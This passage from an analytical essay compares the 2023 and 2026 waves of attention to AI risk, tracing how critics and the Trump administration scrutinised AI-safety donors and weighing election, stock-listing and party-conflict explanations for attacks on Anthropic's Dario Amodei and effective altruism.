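Public attention to AI risk had surged once before. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from CAIS that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Politico's reports on Open Philanthropy's fellows came more than four months later, in October. In 2026 critics traced Coxon's links to donors within a day.

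| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What drew attention | New chatbots and experts' warnings | Break-ins by AI agents, then Coxon and Amodei |
| Time until prominent scrutiny of donors | Over four months | One day after Coxon, seven weeks after the first disclosure |
| Main accusers | Reporters and policy critics | Conservative researchers and the administration |
| What donors allegedly wanted | To distract Congress from immediate rules | To impose rules that would slow the industry |
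| Known official response | A senator's letter 11 months later | No known subpoena by early December |

In both cases scrutiny of the donors followed a surge of attention, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern. The opponents were also better prepared the second time. Politico's reporters had to find out who paid the fellows, but by September 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt had mapped the donors' network, Sacks had named it, and anyone could look up the grants online. The response would probably have been faster in 2026 even if the two surges had been the same size.

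The accusers had also changed, and different accusers used the same grants to make opposite claims about what the donors wanted. Donors can't avoid such accusations by choosing recipients more carefully, because the accusation depends mostly on what the accuser wants from AI policy.

### Election, stock market or party

**The election calendar** is another possible explanation for the attacks. American campaigns become most intense in September, and a political adviser wrote the White House memo. But the memo attacked a company head who wasn't running for office, and Trump's denial of AI risk was unpopular. If the attacks were mainly a campaign tactic, they should have faded quickly after 3 November. A simple check would be to count official posts about effective altruism each week before and after the vote.

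**Anthropic's stock market listing** gave its rivals and their investors a reason to damage the company in September. Curi and Caputo thought the attacks would worry its future shareholders. Safety donors would also lose if the listing went badly. Stan reported that the next wave of philanthropic money, $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies going public. However, no reporting shows that anyone attacked the movement to lower Anthropic's price.

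**Party conflict** is the strongest rival explanation for why the memo targeted Amodei. It made him the face of the movement, although Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also joined the call for a slowdown. White House officials saw his company, Anthropic, as full of liberals. One official said they had advised against a meeting with Trump months earlier because "Dario's a little too weird", so Anthropic's poor access to the White House predates the crisis.

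But the feud had begun by October 2025, so it can't explain why the Defense Department turned on a philosophical movement in mid-September 2026. The warnings explain the timing better. The White House also had a practical reason to answer them, because Trump and his allies feared that a slowdown would help China and hurt share prices.

The administration had also been unhappy with Leading the Future for supporting Democrats as well as Republicans. In March, allies of Trump announced a rival group with a claimed $100 million, and Sacks welcomed the group. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no sign that it had spent money on elections. As of June, the president's side had campaigned loudly against effective altruism but had spent little to elect people who shared its view of AI.
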